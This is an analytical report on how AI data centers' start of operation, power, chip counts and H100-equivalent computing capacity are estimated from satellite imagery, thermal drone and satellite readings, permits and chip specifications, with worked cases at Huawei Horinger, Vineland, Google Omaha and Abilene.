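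If a fan makes two turns a second and the satellite records blue a tenth of a second after red, the blades turn 72 degrees between the two images. On a fan with six blades, each blade ends up only 12 degrees past where the next one was, so the fringe may be faint. At a slightly lower speed, the blades would line up exactly and the red and blue images would match, so a fan without fringes may still be moving.

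Fan size also matters because the sharpest commercial satellites usually record color at about a quarter of the resolution of their black-and-white pictures, and software combines the two. In a 30 cm picture, the original color pixels may be about 1.2 meters wide. A 5.5-meter cooling-tower fan spans four or five of these pixels, but a chiller fan under a meter across is smaller than one. The method is therefore best suited to large cooling towers.

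A white plume is another sign that a cooling tower is working. It forms when the warm, damp air leaving the tower mixes with cold outside air and some of the water vapor condenses. In warm, dry weather there may be no plume even at full load. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers don't evaporate water, so they aren't expected to produce a plume in any weather.

Parked cars and the absence of cranes are weaker evidence that a data center is operating. Krawec notes that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site, and builders also drive to work. A crane suggests unfinished work, but the rest of the building may already be operating. For example, Krawec saw signs of continuing construction at Colossus after it had started operating.

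### Huawei's buildings at Horinger

Epoch AI used all of these signs at a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China. Clearing began in October 2023. The table summarizes the evidence in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* for when each building started operating.

| Date | Building | Evidence | Epoch AI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2025 | 1 | Finished structure | Structurally complete |
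| June 11, 2025 | 1 | Colored fringes on some fans | Operating |
| March 5, 2026 | 1 | Apparent water vapor above some cooling towers | Probably still operating |
| March 5, 2026 | 4 | Cooling towers but no vapor; crane over the building | Not at full capacity |
| May 12, 2026 | 4 | Colored fringes and parked cars | Operating |
| August 18, 2026 | 5 | Finished structure and colored fringes | Operating |
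| December 22, 2026 | 2 | September completion filing, plus three months | Operating (estimate) |
| February 17, 2028 | 6 | Past construction times | Operating (estimate) |

The operating dates for buildings 1, 4 and 5 are when Epoch AI first saw signs of operation, so each building may have started earlier. Building 4 began full operation between March 5 and May 12, 2026, a range of 68 days. Building 5 was not quite structurally complete on May 12, which leaves a range of up to 98 days for its start. Building 1 was already complete in February 2025, 107 days before Epoch AI found moving fans, and the published entry doesn't record whether the fans were moving in February.

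On March 5, vapor above Building 1 showed that the weather was cold enough for plumes, which made the lack of vapor above Building 4 more informative. Building 4 could still have been running a light load, and Epoch AI concluded only that it wasn't operating at full capacity.

A local government announced that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI assumes that the structure was finished then and that fitting out the servers takes three months, which gives a date in late December. But its own entry for June 7 already describes the structure as complete, with some construction equipment around it. Counting three months from June 7 would give early September.

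A three-month allowance is plausible given the images of Building 5, which went from nearly complete to operating in no more than 98 days. Building 4's structure was finished in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but the building still wasn't at full capacity 374 days later. The missing towers may explain much of that delay, but the two buildings show that a standard allowance can be far from the actual time.

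Epoch AI estimates the date for Building 6, February 17, 2028, by averaging two construction times. Earlier buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, while a similar Huawei building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. A simple average is 640 days, which implies that work on the shell started in mid-May 2026. The Wuhu figure alone would give November 2027, and the two-year figure alone would give May 2028. The published date is the middle of this six-month range, so it is less exact than the dates of the images, even though it is also given to the day.

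Epoch AI also uses these dates to decide when to add each building's estimated computing capacity to the site's total, so a wrong date puts that capacity in the wrong month.

### Thermal drone flights at Vineland

Heat is more direct evidence of operation than a finished roof or an installed chiller. It has been especially useful at Vineland, where the developer DataOne is building a data center for Nebius, a Dutch AI infrastructure company. IIR Energy listed the first building as operational from October 31, 2025, but other evidence suggests different dates.

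| Date | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Chillers for 25 MW in place, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues | DataOne had delivered the first half of the building |
| October 2025 | Maintenance logs | Somebody had turned on the first gas generators |
| December 15, 2025 | Satellite image without all the chillers for the other half | The full 50 MW wasn't ready |
| January or February 2026 | Estimate by Knuhtsen and colleagues | The full 50 MW was complete |
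| March 9, 2026 | Thermal drone flight | Cooling equipment cold |
| April 15, 2026 | Satellite image showing about 30 chillers | Enough cooling for 50 MW |
| June 3, 2026 | Thermal drone flight | Cooling equipment still cold |
| June 25, 2026 | Thermal drone flight | Some cooling equipment warm; about 25 of 62 generators running |

The maintenance logs come from Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*. Floodlight later flew its own thermal drone over the site and found at least 45 of the 62 generators running.

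Epoch AI estimates that the building became operational around early 2026, based on the chillers, the developer's statements and SemiAnalysis's estimate. Thermal images from SynMax's flights suggest that it wasn't carrying a substantial load on March 9 or June 3. These images are better evidence of operation than the chillers, which show only that the building could run.

The accounts may also concern different events. A developer can deliver a building with power and cooling before the tenant has installed its servers. If DataOne finished the 50 MW in January or February and Nebius then needed the three months that Epoch AI allows at Horinger, the servers would have been ready in April or May, fairly close to the first warm reading in June.

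SynMax had to distinguish server heat from solar heat. On June 3, the warm areas were bare concrete, exposed metal and parts of the roof, while the cooling equipment was uniformly cold. On June 25, some banks of cooling equipment were warm and others beside them were cool. The sun would have warmed neighboring banks about equally, so the difference suggests that the building was running at part of its capacity.

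SynMax calls the cold reading on June 3 definitive, which is fair for a building near full load. With 50 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would give off about 70 MW of heat. SynMax gives a range of 50 to 170 MW, but the top of that range would require a PUE of 3.4. A few racks under test would give off much less heat and might warm only one chiller. Each thermal image also captures only one moment, so two cold readings can't rule out short periods of operation between them.

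Running generators don't prove that servers are running. If the logs are right, some generators ran months before the cooling equipment was warm, perhaps for testing or to supply construction work. The generators stand about 500 meters from the halls, and SynMax didn't mention them in its reports on the first two flights. It estimated that the 25 generators were supplying 35 to 50 MW on June 25, but at the 1 to 1.5 MW it considers typical for each unit, they would supply about 25 to 38 MW.

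If the building was idle until June 3, its first substantial load began between June 3 and June 25. This 22-day bracket is much narrower than those at Horinger, but it required three drone flights over the site.

Repeated drone flights can't date the start of operation if they begin after it. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that all the heat exchangers at Abilene's first two buildings were warm in late 2025, while workers were still installing equipment at the next two. The developer, Crusoe, gave September 30 as the start of operation, but IIR Energy gave July 31. The drone images confirmed that both buildings were running at the time of the flight, but couldn't be used to determine which date was right.

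Engineers test cooling systems with large electric heaters before the servers are ready, and these heaters give off heat as working servers do. SynMax describes the warm equipment at Abilene as proof of live AI work, but such tests could also warm it. Steady heat on several visits is better evidence of normal operation than one warm reading, though it doesn't identify the chips inside.

### Thermal images from orbit

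Free satellite data can show the heat around a data center, but only at coarse resolution. An investigation by the news outlet Amenaza Roboto, published by the Pulitzer Center, used the American Landsat satellites to study a 12 MW data center. The thermal sensor has a resolution of 100 meters, which processing can refine to 30 meters. The building was visibly warmer than its surroundings in the data. Because the records go back to 2000, an analyst can compare temperatures before and after construction.

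That comparison alone can't date the start of operation. Replacing grass with a roof and a parking lot makes the land warmer even if there are no computers inside. A second rise in temperature after construction finished would be better evidence that the servers had started running.

Commercial thermal satellites can distinguish between parts of a site. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, at 3.5-meter resolution, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and distinguishes active parts of the site from dormant ones. The company didn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms' mine, which uses 700 MW, is in Rockdale.

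The SatVu image was probably about two years old, because it came from HotSat-1, which failed in December 2023. SatVu nevertheless described it as showing activity in near real time. The release doesn't compare the heat with the operator's records of which machines were on. The image shows that a satellite can find hot equipment at a very large site, but not how small a load the satellite could detect or how accurately it could date the start of operation.

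Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* quotes SatVu's Thomas Cobti, who expects the company's thermal images to show when a data center turns on its cooling. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that heat often reveals the start of operation days or weeks before an announcement. It also says the monitoring works regardless of weather, which can't be literally true of a thermal camera because cloud blocks infrared radiation from the ground.

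Night images should be better than daytime images for judging whether a data center is running, because sunshine heats roofs and pavement, which can hide the heat from equipment. *Satellite*, the World Meteorological Organization's entry for HotSat-2, lists an orbit that crosses the equator at about noon, local solar time, when sunshine is strong. The same orbit crosses the night side of Earth at about midnight, when the sun's effect is much smaller.

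SatVu's early HotSat-2 results concern oil and gas sites. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes an image of the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba from April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) reports that analysts used the satellite, along with other data, to confirm that part of a gas export terminal in Texas was running. These results make detection at a large data center more plausible, but equipment at a refinery or gas plant is much hotter than a row of chillers.

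More satellites would narrow the date brackets. In December 2026, SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first images from the next satellite in the series. SatVu eventually wants enough satellites to revisit a site 20 times a day, which could date a building's first detectable heat to within an hour or two in clear weather.

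## From cooling equipment to megawatts and chips

Warm cooling equipment shows that a data center is running, but not how much computing it can do. To estimate that, Epoch AI uses the fans outside to estimate how much heat the site can release, then uses that figure to estimate IT power. From the IT power it estimates the number of chips and their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so an error in an early step carries through to the final estimate.

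### From fans to cooling capacity

Cooling capacity is the rate at which equipment can remove heat. Engineers can state it in megawatts, like electrical power. Epoch AI's staff took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for features that predict capacity and are visible from above. For an air-cooled chiller, they use the number of fans. They have a separate model for cooling towers, which also uses the diameter of the fans. The total is then a simple product:

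total cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

Counting fans works for chillers because manufacturers make larger models mostly by adding more coil and fan sections. Cooling-tower fans vary much more in size, and the air a fan can move depends on its area, which grows with the square of its diameter. In an image with 30 cm pixels, overestimating the diameter of a 5.5-meter fan by one pixel raises the estimated area by about 11 percent.

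Researchers in Germany and Switzerland have used a similar method across Manhattan. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Using AI to Measure Cooling Demand from Aerial Imagery* describes their software, which finds cooling units in aerial images, counts their fans and calculates their capacity. It found about 10.6 gigawatts of installed cooling and an annual demand of 10 terawatt-hours, equivalent to only about 940 hours a year at full capacity. Data centers use their cooling far more steadily than office buildings do, but for both, a fan count gives only the maximum cooling capacity.

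### From cooling capacity to power

Epoch AI uses two formulas to convert cooling capacity into electrical power:

IT power = total cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the outdoor equipment has to remove from power supplies and lighting, as well as from the computers. It must be more than 1 because the computers produce only part of the total heat. It should be less than the peak PUE because the site can't produce more heat than the electricity it takes in.

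A rule of thumb in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* narrows this range. Cooling typically uses 60 to 80 percent of the electricity that doesn't go to the computers, and the rest goes to electrical losses, lighting and offices. At a site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4, those remaining uses would take 8 to 16 MW of the other 40 MW. If all of that became heat inside the building, the cooling overhead would be about 1.08 to 1.16. This is only a rough check, because the rule describes typical consumption rather than consumption on the hottest day of the year.

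The peak PUE values of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else are rounded estimates based on judgment. Epoch AI cites an average PUE of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW, from the Uptime Institute, an industry body. It also cites 1.35 for a typical rented data center with recent Nvidia chips. PUE tends to be higher with air cooling than with evaporative cooling.

Assuming a PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises estimated facility power by 17 percent for the same IT power. PUE can also mislead an analyst who compares air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers. SemiAnalysis points out that the fans inside a server normally count as IT equipment. A liquid-cooled server needs less fan power, so its data center can have a higher PUE while using less electricity overall.

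### The cooling towers at Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its tower model with a picture of one building at Google's Omaha site. Seven cooling towers stand beside it, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and the published result is 210.5 MW of cooling. The staff compared this with a maximum water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute in a permit document. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, a unit equal to 15,000 BTU per hour or 4,396 watts:

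144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, but they don't seem to cover the same towers. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environmental regulator, gives a total of 144,480 gallons per minute for 14 towers at two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would therefore handle 72,240 gallons per minute, which converts to about 106 MW. The permit applicant, Westwood Solutions LLC, represents Google, according to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*.

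Either the 210.5 MW covers both buildings and the caption wrongly attributes it to one, or the model's figure for one building is twice the capacity in the permit. The first explanation fits the site's database entry, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, much better. The entry lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, but a building with 210.5 MW of cooling and no spare equipment would have at least 175 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

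Split evenly between the two buildings, the 210.5 MW comes to about 105 MW each, or 7.5 MW per fan. By the formula, each building's IT power is then between 88 MW, if the cooling overhead equals the peak PUE of 1.2, and 105 MW, if there is no overhead. The database lists 79 MW, which is below this range. A spare tower could explain the difference, because the other six would provide about 90 MW. That is 1.14 times the listed IT power, which is within the expected range for cooling overhead.

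The conversion from water flow is also approximate, because the heat that a tower removes depends on how far the water cools as well as how much passes through. The convention of 3 gallons per minute per ton assumes the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. If it cooled by 15 degrees, the same flow would carry 50% more heat, or about 318 MW for the 14 towers. The permit is good evidence of the number of towers and their flow, but it supports the megawatt figure only if the towers operate near the conventional conditions.

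### Six estimates for Abilene

Abilene is better documented because the companies have published some of the figures. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building, including direct reports and results from the cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power, and Epoch's staff chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

The published figures allow checks on that choice. Crusoe, the developer, reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which becomes 144 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. The site's two substations, of 200 MW and 1,000 MW, total 1,200 MW, or 150 MW for each of the eight buildings.

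A third check starts with the chips. Epoch AI's entry for the site assumes 50,000 GB200 chips in Building 1. Nvidia rates these at about 1,200 watts each, so the chips alone would use 60 MW. Servers and networks bring that to about 104 MW of IT power, and multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 146 MW for the facility.

These results are similar partly because they rely on some of the same information. Crusoe's 2024 impact report included both the power capacity and the number of chips, so the chip calculation mainly shows that the developer's figures are consistent with each other. Oracle, which owns the chips, later gave a somewhat more independent figure. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is again 103 MW per building, though Oracle may have been repeating the design figure rather than reporting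 a measurement.

The highest of the six estimates is 190 MW per building, 29 percent above the chosen estimate of 147 MW. Across eight buildings, using the higher estimate would raise the site's facility power from about 1.18 to 1.52 gigawatts, a difference as big as the power use of a large data center.

### How accurate the cooling model is

The main weakness of the cooling model is that a machine's capacity varies with its operating point, the combination of conditions it runs under. A chiller removes more heat on a mild day than on a hot one, and more when the water it supplies can be warmer. According to Epoch AI, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on the operating point.

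Counting more machines doesn't reduce this error. A hundred identical chillers at one site all work in the same weather and supply water at about the same temperature, so if the model's estimate is 30 percent too high for one, it is 30 percent too high for all. If an analyst miscounts the fans on a few chillers, by contrast, some of the mistakes may cancel out.

Errors in practice have been smaller than a factor of two. Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its estimates there as nearly perfect. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. If the same range holds elsewhere, a prediction of 100 MW means a true value between about 85 and 130 MW.

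These comparisons make the model look more accurate than it may be at a new site. According to a footnote, the largest error was originally higher, and the staff then tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations, so it should do well on the sites in that data. A fairer test would compare the tuned model, without further changes, with sites whose capacity became public later. The reference values also contain errors, since a chip count doesn't measure electricity directly.

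Based on additional analysis, Epoch AI expects 80 percent of IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is the more useful figure for a new site. If the estimate is 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. This range applies only if the equipment was identified correctly. Treating Fairwater's condensers as cooling towers caused a much larger error.

### Other routes to power

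Permits, generators, substations and gas turbines can provide a second estimate of power. The table gives these estimates for Omaha's first two buildings and for the whole Abilene site. The generator figure comes from fuel ratings in the NDEE document, and the turbine figure from permit documents that Cleanview examined.

| Evidence | Power it suggests | Facility power from the database figures | Likely reason for the difference |
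|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, 81 large backup generators | 207 to 236 MW | 190 MW | Spare generators |
| Abilene, two substations | 1,200 MW | 1,176 MW | Small margin or rounding |
| Abilene, gas turbines in the initial plan | 360 MW | 1,176 MW | Grid supplies the rest |

The permit rates most of the Omaha generators at 25.5 million BTU per hour, which measures the fuel they burn rather than the electricity they produce. The ratings of all 81 add up to about 591 MW of heat. Diesel generators of this size typically turn 35 to 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, which leaves 207 to 236 MW. Treating the heat figure as electrical capacity would therefore overestimate the site's power by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9.

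Even a correct generator total measures only the load that the owner wants to keep running in a power cut. Owners have often bought enough generators for the whole site, plus spares. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. The Omaha method would greatly underestimate peak power at such a site.

Permits are better evidence of what a company plans than of what it has built. In July 2026, the same regulator, now called the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, proposed in its notice *Westwood Solutions LLC* to allow 24 more cooling towers and 76 more large generators at Omaha. If the new towers have the same capacity per fan as the existing ones, they would add about 360 MW of cooling. But in May, the land for Buildings 4 and 5 was still empty. Adding all the new towers to the 14 in the earlier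 permit would give 2.7 times the cooling capacity of the first two buildings, although the notice doesn't show how many of the new towers have been built.

Substation capacity is similarly misleading while a site is growing. In January 2026, Abilene's 1-gigawatt substation looked nearly complete, but Epoch AI considered only two of the site's eight buildings operational. The site's two substations together had about four times the capacity those two buildings needed. Substation capacity came close to the site's needs only after the rest of the site caught up. The comparison also required a published capacity, because the size of a substation's yard is a poor guide to its capacity, as the old substation at Colossus showed.

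Gas turbines are useful for estimating total power only when they supply the whole site. Dividing the 360 MW of turbine capacity at Abilene among its eight buildings would give 45 MW each, less than a third of the chosen estimate. Adding the turbine capacity to the substation capacity would give 1,560 MW and could count the same demand twice, as at Colossus.

These methods work best as checks on the cooling estimate. Installed cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use now, but with a wide margin of error. Permits can give exact numbers, but the equipment they list may never be installed. If the two estimates cover the same buildings and roughly agree, a large error in either is less likely.

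### From power to chips

The next step is to divide IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the equipment around it:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead is server power divided by chip power, and IT overhead is IT power divided by server power. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for all chips, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 system. For Nvidia chips, it calculates server overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined overhead of 1.74, which is the GB200's server overhead of about 1.53 multiplied by 1.14.

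Computing capacity then follows from two more formulas:

performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number in the last formula is the H100's maximum 8-bit performance. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that, 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, because Nvidia assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Most AI work doesn't use sparsity, so analysts have to halve the advertised figure.

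For one Abilene building, 103 MW divided by 1,200 watts and by 1.74 gives about 49,300 chips. Each GB200 chip can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second without sparsity, or 2.5 times as many as an H100. The building therefore has about 125,000 H100e, close to the 127,000 in Epoch AI's entry.

When the number of chips is public, the calculation can run backward to give IT power:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

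Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but companies rarely publish the numbers it requires. Chip names can also be ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has found that the smaller number is usually meant. A site's reported power can help show which number is right. At Abilene, 100,000 chips per building would need about 209 MW of IT power, twice what the developer reported.

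The 1.74 factor may not suit every server. Globaia (2026), which republishes the database, lists one of xAI's smaller sites at 11,470 H100e and 17.3 MW. If the site uses H100 chips, that is about 1,500 watts per chip, or 2.15 times the chip's rated 700 watts. Using 1.74 there would have overestimated the number of chips by 24 percent. Google's and Huawei's servers could differ from Nvidia's by a similar amount, and an outside analyst would be unlikely to notice.

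### How chip type changes the result

Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the site's owner and opening date. It estimates which chips each company acquired in each quarter and assumes that the company installs them one quarter later. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia B200 chips. Some of the chip ownership data comes from earlier estimates of the same data centers, so Epoch AI avoids circular reasoning by using only the parts that have another basis.

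Estimates of computing capacity depend heavily on this inference. Epoch AI gives all five Omaha buildings the same IT power, 79 MW each, but very different amounts of computing.

| Building | Estimated start of operation | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
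| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

Building 5 would have ten times the computing capacity of Building 1 with the same power. The figures for Buildings 4 and 5 are forecasts, because the buildings hadn't been built by May 2026 and Google hasn't installed their chips yet. Dating a building wrongly also makes the estimate of its computing capacity wrong. The six months between Buildings 4 and 5 raise that estimate by about a third, even though the building and its cooling are the same.

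The chip maker also affects how much computing capacity a site gets per megawatt of IT power. The next table gives this ratio for six sites. The Ulanqab figures come from *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, Epoch AI's entry for another data center in Inner Mongolia. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Site | Estimated chips | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |
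| VNET, Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 |
| xAI, QTS Atlanta | Nvidia H100 | 11,470 | 17.3 MW | 660 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 |
| Google, Omaha | Google TPU v5e, v5p, v6e and v7 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 840 |
| OpenAI, Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 |

An analyst who knew only that a site had 100 MW of IT power could estimate its computing capacity at anywhere from 48,000 to 124,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Knowing who owns the chips would narrow that range more than a sharper image of the cooling fans would.

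The low figures for Huawei roughly agree with an earlier comparison. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that Nvidia's GB200 system did 2.6 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's large 910C system. The table's figure for Abilene is 2.2 times that for Ulanqab and 2.6 times that for Horinger. The closer match with Horinger is probably partly luck, because that site also has some older 910B chips.

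Empty racks also lower Horinger's figure of 480 H100e per MW. Epoch AI multiplies the reported chip capacity of Horinger's buildings by about 76 percent, the reported share of occupied racks in the area. If the 170 MW is what the buildings could draw with every rack full, filling the racks would raise the ratio to about 630 H100e per MW. Part of the gap between Horinger and Omaha would then come from empty racks rather than less efficient chips.

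Newer chips don't always raise the estimated H100e per MW. Horinger's Building 6, which should open in 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, adds 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e to the projection, or about 270 H100e per MW, little more than half the site's current figure. The projection multiplies a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by the same 76 percent occupancy rate, so it depends on whether both figures are right for that building.

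H100-equivalents also reflect a site's capacity for some kinds of work better than others. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit performance because it believes most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers. Companies are more likely to use 4-bit numbers when they run finished models for users. Two sites with the same H100e could therefore differ in how many users they can serve.

### One site from fans to computing

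Google's first two Omaha buildings show how the uncertainties combine. Suppose the analyst has no permit for the buildings but knows that Google owns the chips. The 28 fans suggest 210.5 MW of cooling, and the central estimate of IT power is 158 MW. The table applies the factor of 1.4 in both directions and keeps the peak PUE at 1.2.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 113 MW | 158 MW | 221 MW |
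| Facility power | 135 MW | 190 MW | 265 MW |
| H100e per MW | 510 | 560 | 1,410 |
| Computing capacity | 57,000 H100e | 88,000 H100e | 311,000 H100e |

The low case assumes that both buildings have the same mix of chips as Building 1. The high case assumes that Google has since replaced their chips with the kind used in Building 3. Epoch AI's entry gives no sign of this, but replacing chips inside existing halls might not change anything visible from above.

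The high estimate of power is about twice the low one, but the high estimate of computing capacity is more than five times the low one. If Google hasn't replaced any chips, the highest reasonable density is Building 2's, about 610 H100e per MW, and the top of the computing range falls to about 135,000 H100e. Most of the range above that comes from the possibility that Google has replaced chips, which recounting the fans can't rule out.

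## What the images cannot settle about installed computing

The estimate of computing capacity at Omaha depends more on which chips Google has installed than on the number of fans outside. A statement such as "the company is running 100,000 AI chips in Texas" is also hard to establish from images, because it combines five claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What images contribute | What else an analyst needs |
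|---|---|---|
| The data center exists | Its position, size and stage of construction | Permits or company statements that identify the owner |
| It can cool and power a given amount of computing | The type and number of cooling units, generators and transformers | Permits, equipment specifications, the utility's capacity figures |
| AI chips are in the racks | Almost nothing once the roof is on | Chip sales, customs records, company statements, inspection |
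| The chips are running | Moving fans, water vapor or heat | Electricity records, company statements, inspection |
| A named company uses them for a named purpose | Nothing direct | Contracts, company statements, inspection of the work itself |

404 Media quoted an entry in which Epoch AI's staff wrote that a site's gas turbines looked connected, with little construction around them. The staff concluded from this and from earlier tweets by xAI's Elon Musk that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating. The satellite image supported the claim about power, but the number and type of chips must have come from Musk, because an image of turbines doesn't show them.

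### Empty racks and spare cooling

Companies install enough cooling for a full hall, often with spare units, but may take months to fill the hall with servers. Suppose a hall has 12 groups of chillers, each able to support 10 MW of IT power. Two groups are spares, so the design capacity is 100 MW. If only 60 percent of the racks hold servers, the installed servers can draw 60 MW. An analyst who counts the chillers correctly and has a perfect cooling model will still estimate 120 MW, twice the correct figure. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for errors in IT power doesn't cover this difference, because the factor applies to the building's capacity and not to how full the racks are.

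The formula that converts IT power into a number of chips assumes that the servers can use all of that power. At Horinger, Epoch AI could lower its estimate because it had a reported occupancy rate for the area. Without such a report, an analyst has little basis for judging whether a hall is full or half empty.

Krawec's report for the Federation of American Scientists suggests studying the interior in archived satellite images taken before the roof went on, when the foundations may show how the builders planned to arrange the racks. The number of rows limits how many racks will fit, but the power of a rack can vary tenfold, so the same rows could draw 10 MW or 100 MW. The images also can't show how many racks the owner went on to buy.

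Spending is better evidence of installed computing than images are. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the land, building and utility connections. At those rates, a 100 MW site costs about $1.2 billion without servers and networks and $3.8 billion with them. The difference would be obvious in accounts that listed spending by site, but a large company may publish only a total.

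Images of the Ajman building, for example, show nothing about its chips. The roof was well advanced in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, and it would have looked the same if the department had refused. Customs records could show that chips had reached the country, and sales records might identify the buyer. To place them in a particular hall, an analyst would still need a delivery record, a company statement or a visit.

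### Signs of activity

Moving fans are stronger evidence when there are many of them. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites colored fringes on many fans and cars at the entrances as strong evidence that two buildings are operating, and credits the site with 133 MW of IT power and 151,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports fringes on only a few fans on the first building and credits that site with no power or computing. This is sensible because engineers also turn on fans to test them. But somebody has to judge how many moving fans are enough, and that judgment can change the estimate by a whole building's capacity.

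Counting moving fans doesn't measure the load either. Ten fans at half speed move as much air as five at full speed but use about a quarter of the power, because a fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed. An operator with a half-empty hall therefore has reason to run every fan slowly. Krawec notes that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't determine the speed of their fans.

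Thermal images can show which parts of a site are active. SatVu tells investors that its satellites can reveal when only one part of a campus that a company calls operational is drawing power. SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update Expanded Data Center Coverage* describes thermal drone flights over two campuses in Ashburn, Virginia, in December 2025. SynMax then changed the recorded status of projects where the heat didn't match its records. Heat is good evidence that equipment is on, but ordinary servers also produce heat.

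Thermal images do not reveal what kind of chips a site runs, and cryptocurrency mines are the clearest example. The mine at Rockdale, Texas, uses about as much electricity as 300,000 homes, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Its thermal image shows hot chillers and transformers, as an image of a busy AI site would. An analyst who mistook its 700 MW for the IT power of an AI data center and applied the range of chip efficiencies in Epoch AI's database would estimate roughly 340,000 to 870,000 H100e. The true figure could be close to zero, because bitcoin miners use specialized chips that are no use for AI.

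Electricity records show how much power a site uses. If a hall with 100 MW of IT capacity draws only 30 MW month after month, many of its racks are probably empty or idle. But the records don't show whether the power goes to AI chips or other computers.

### Owners, tenants and purposes

If Oracle rented half of its chips at Abilene to someone other than OpenAI, the satellite images would look the same. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies' agreements to rent computing are often secret.

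Epoch AI's database lists Google as the owner of the chips at Omaha but labels the user "Google DeepMind (speculative)." DeepMind is Google's AI research laboratory, so the guess is reasonable, but Google could also use the chips for its search engine or rent them to cloud customers.

Cloud companies may also put AI chips and ordinary servers in the same hall, where they share the cooling. If the AI chips use half the power and an analyst assigns all of it to them, the estimate of AI computing will be twice as high as it should be.

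The purpose of the chips is even harder to establish, because the same chips can train a model one week and answer users' questions the next. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that measurements such as power draw may distinguish AI development from deployment, but are too coarse to check a rule against one particular type of training. Taking these measurements would also require far more access than a satellite provides.

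### The dispute over estimates of capacity

Heim and Pilz argued in 2024, according to Krawec's summary, that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract. All three points are well founded. The chips are under a roof, sites in Epoch AI's database differ by a factor of 2.6 in computing per megawatt, and the equipment outside sets only an upper limit on how much power the computers can use.

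Krawec accepts the point about the chips but defends using images to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Epoch AI goes a little further and says its database uses satellite images and permits to verify capacity independently, whereas its earlier list of computing clusters relied mainly on company disclosures and news reports.

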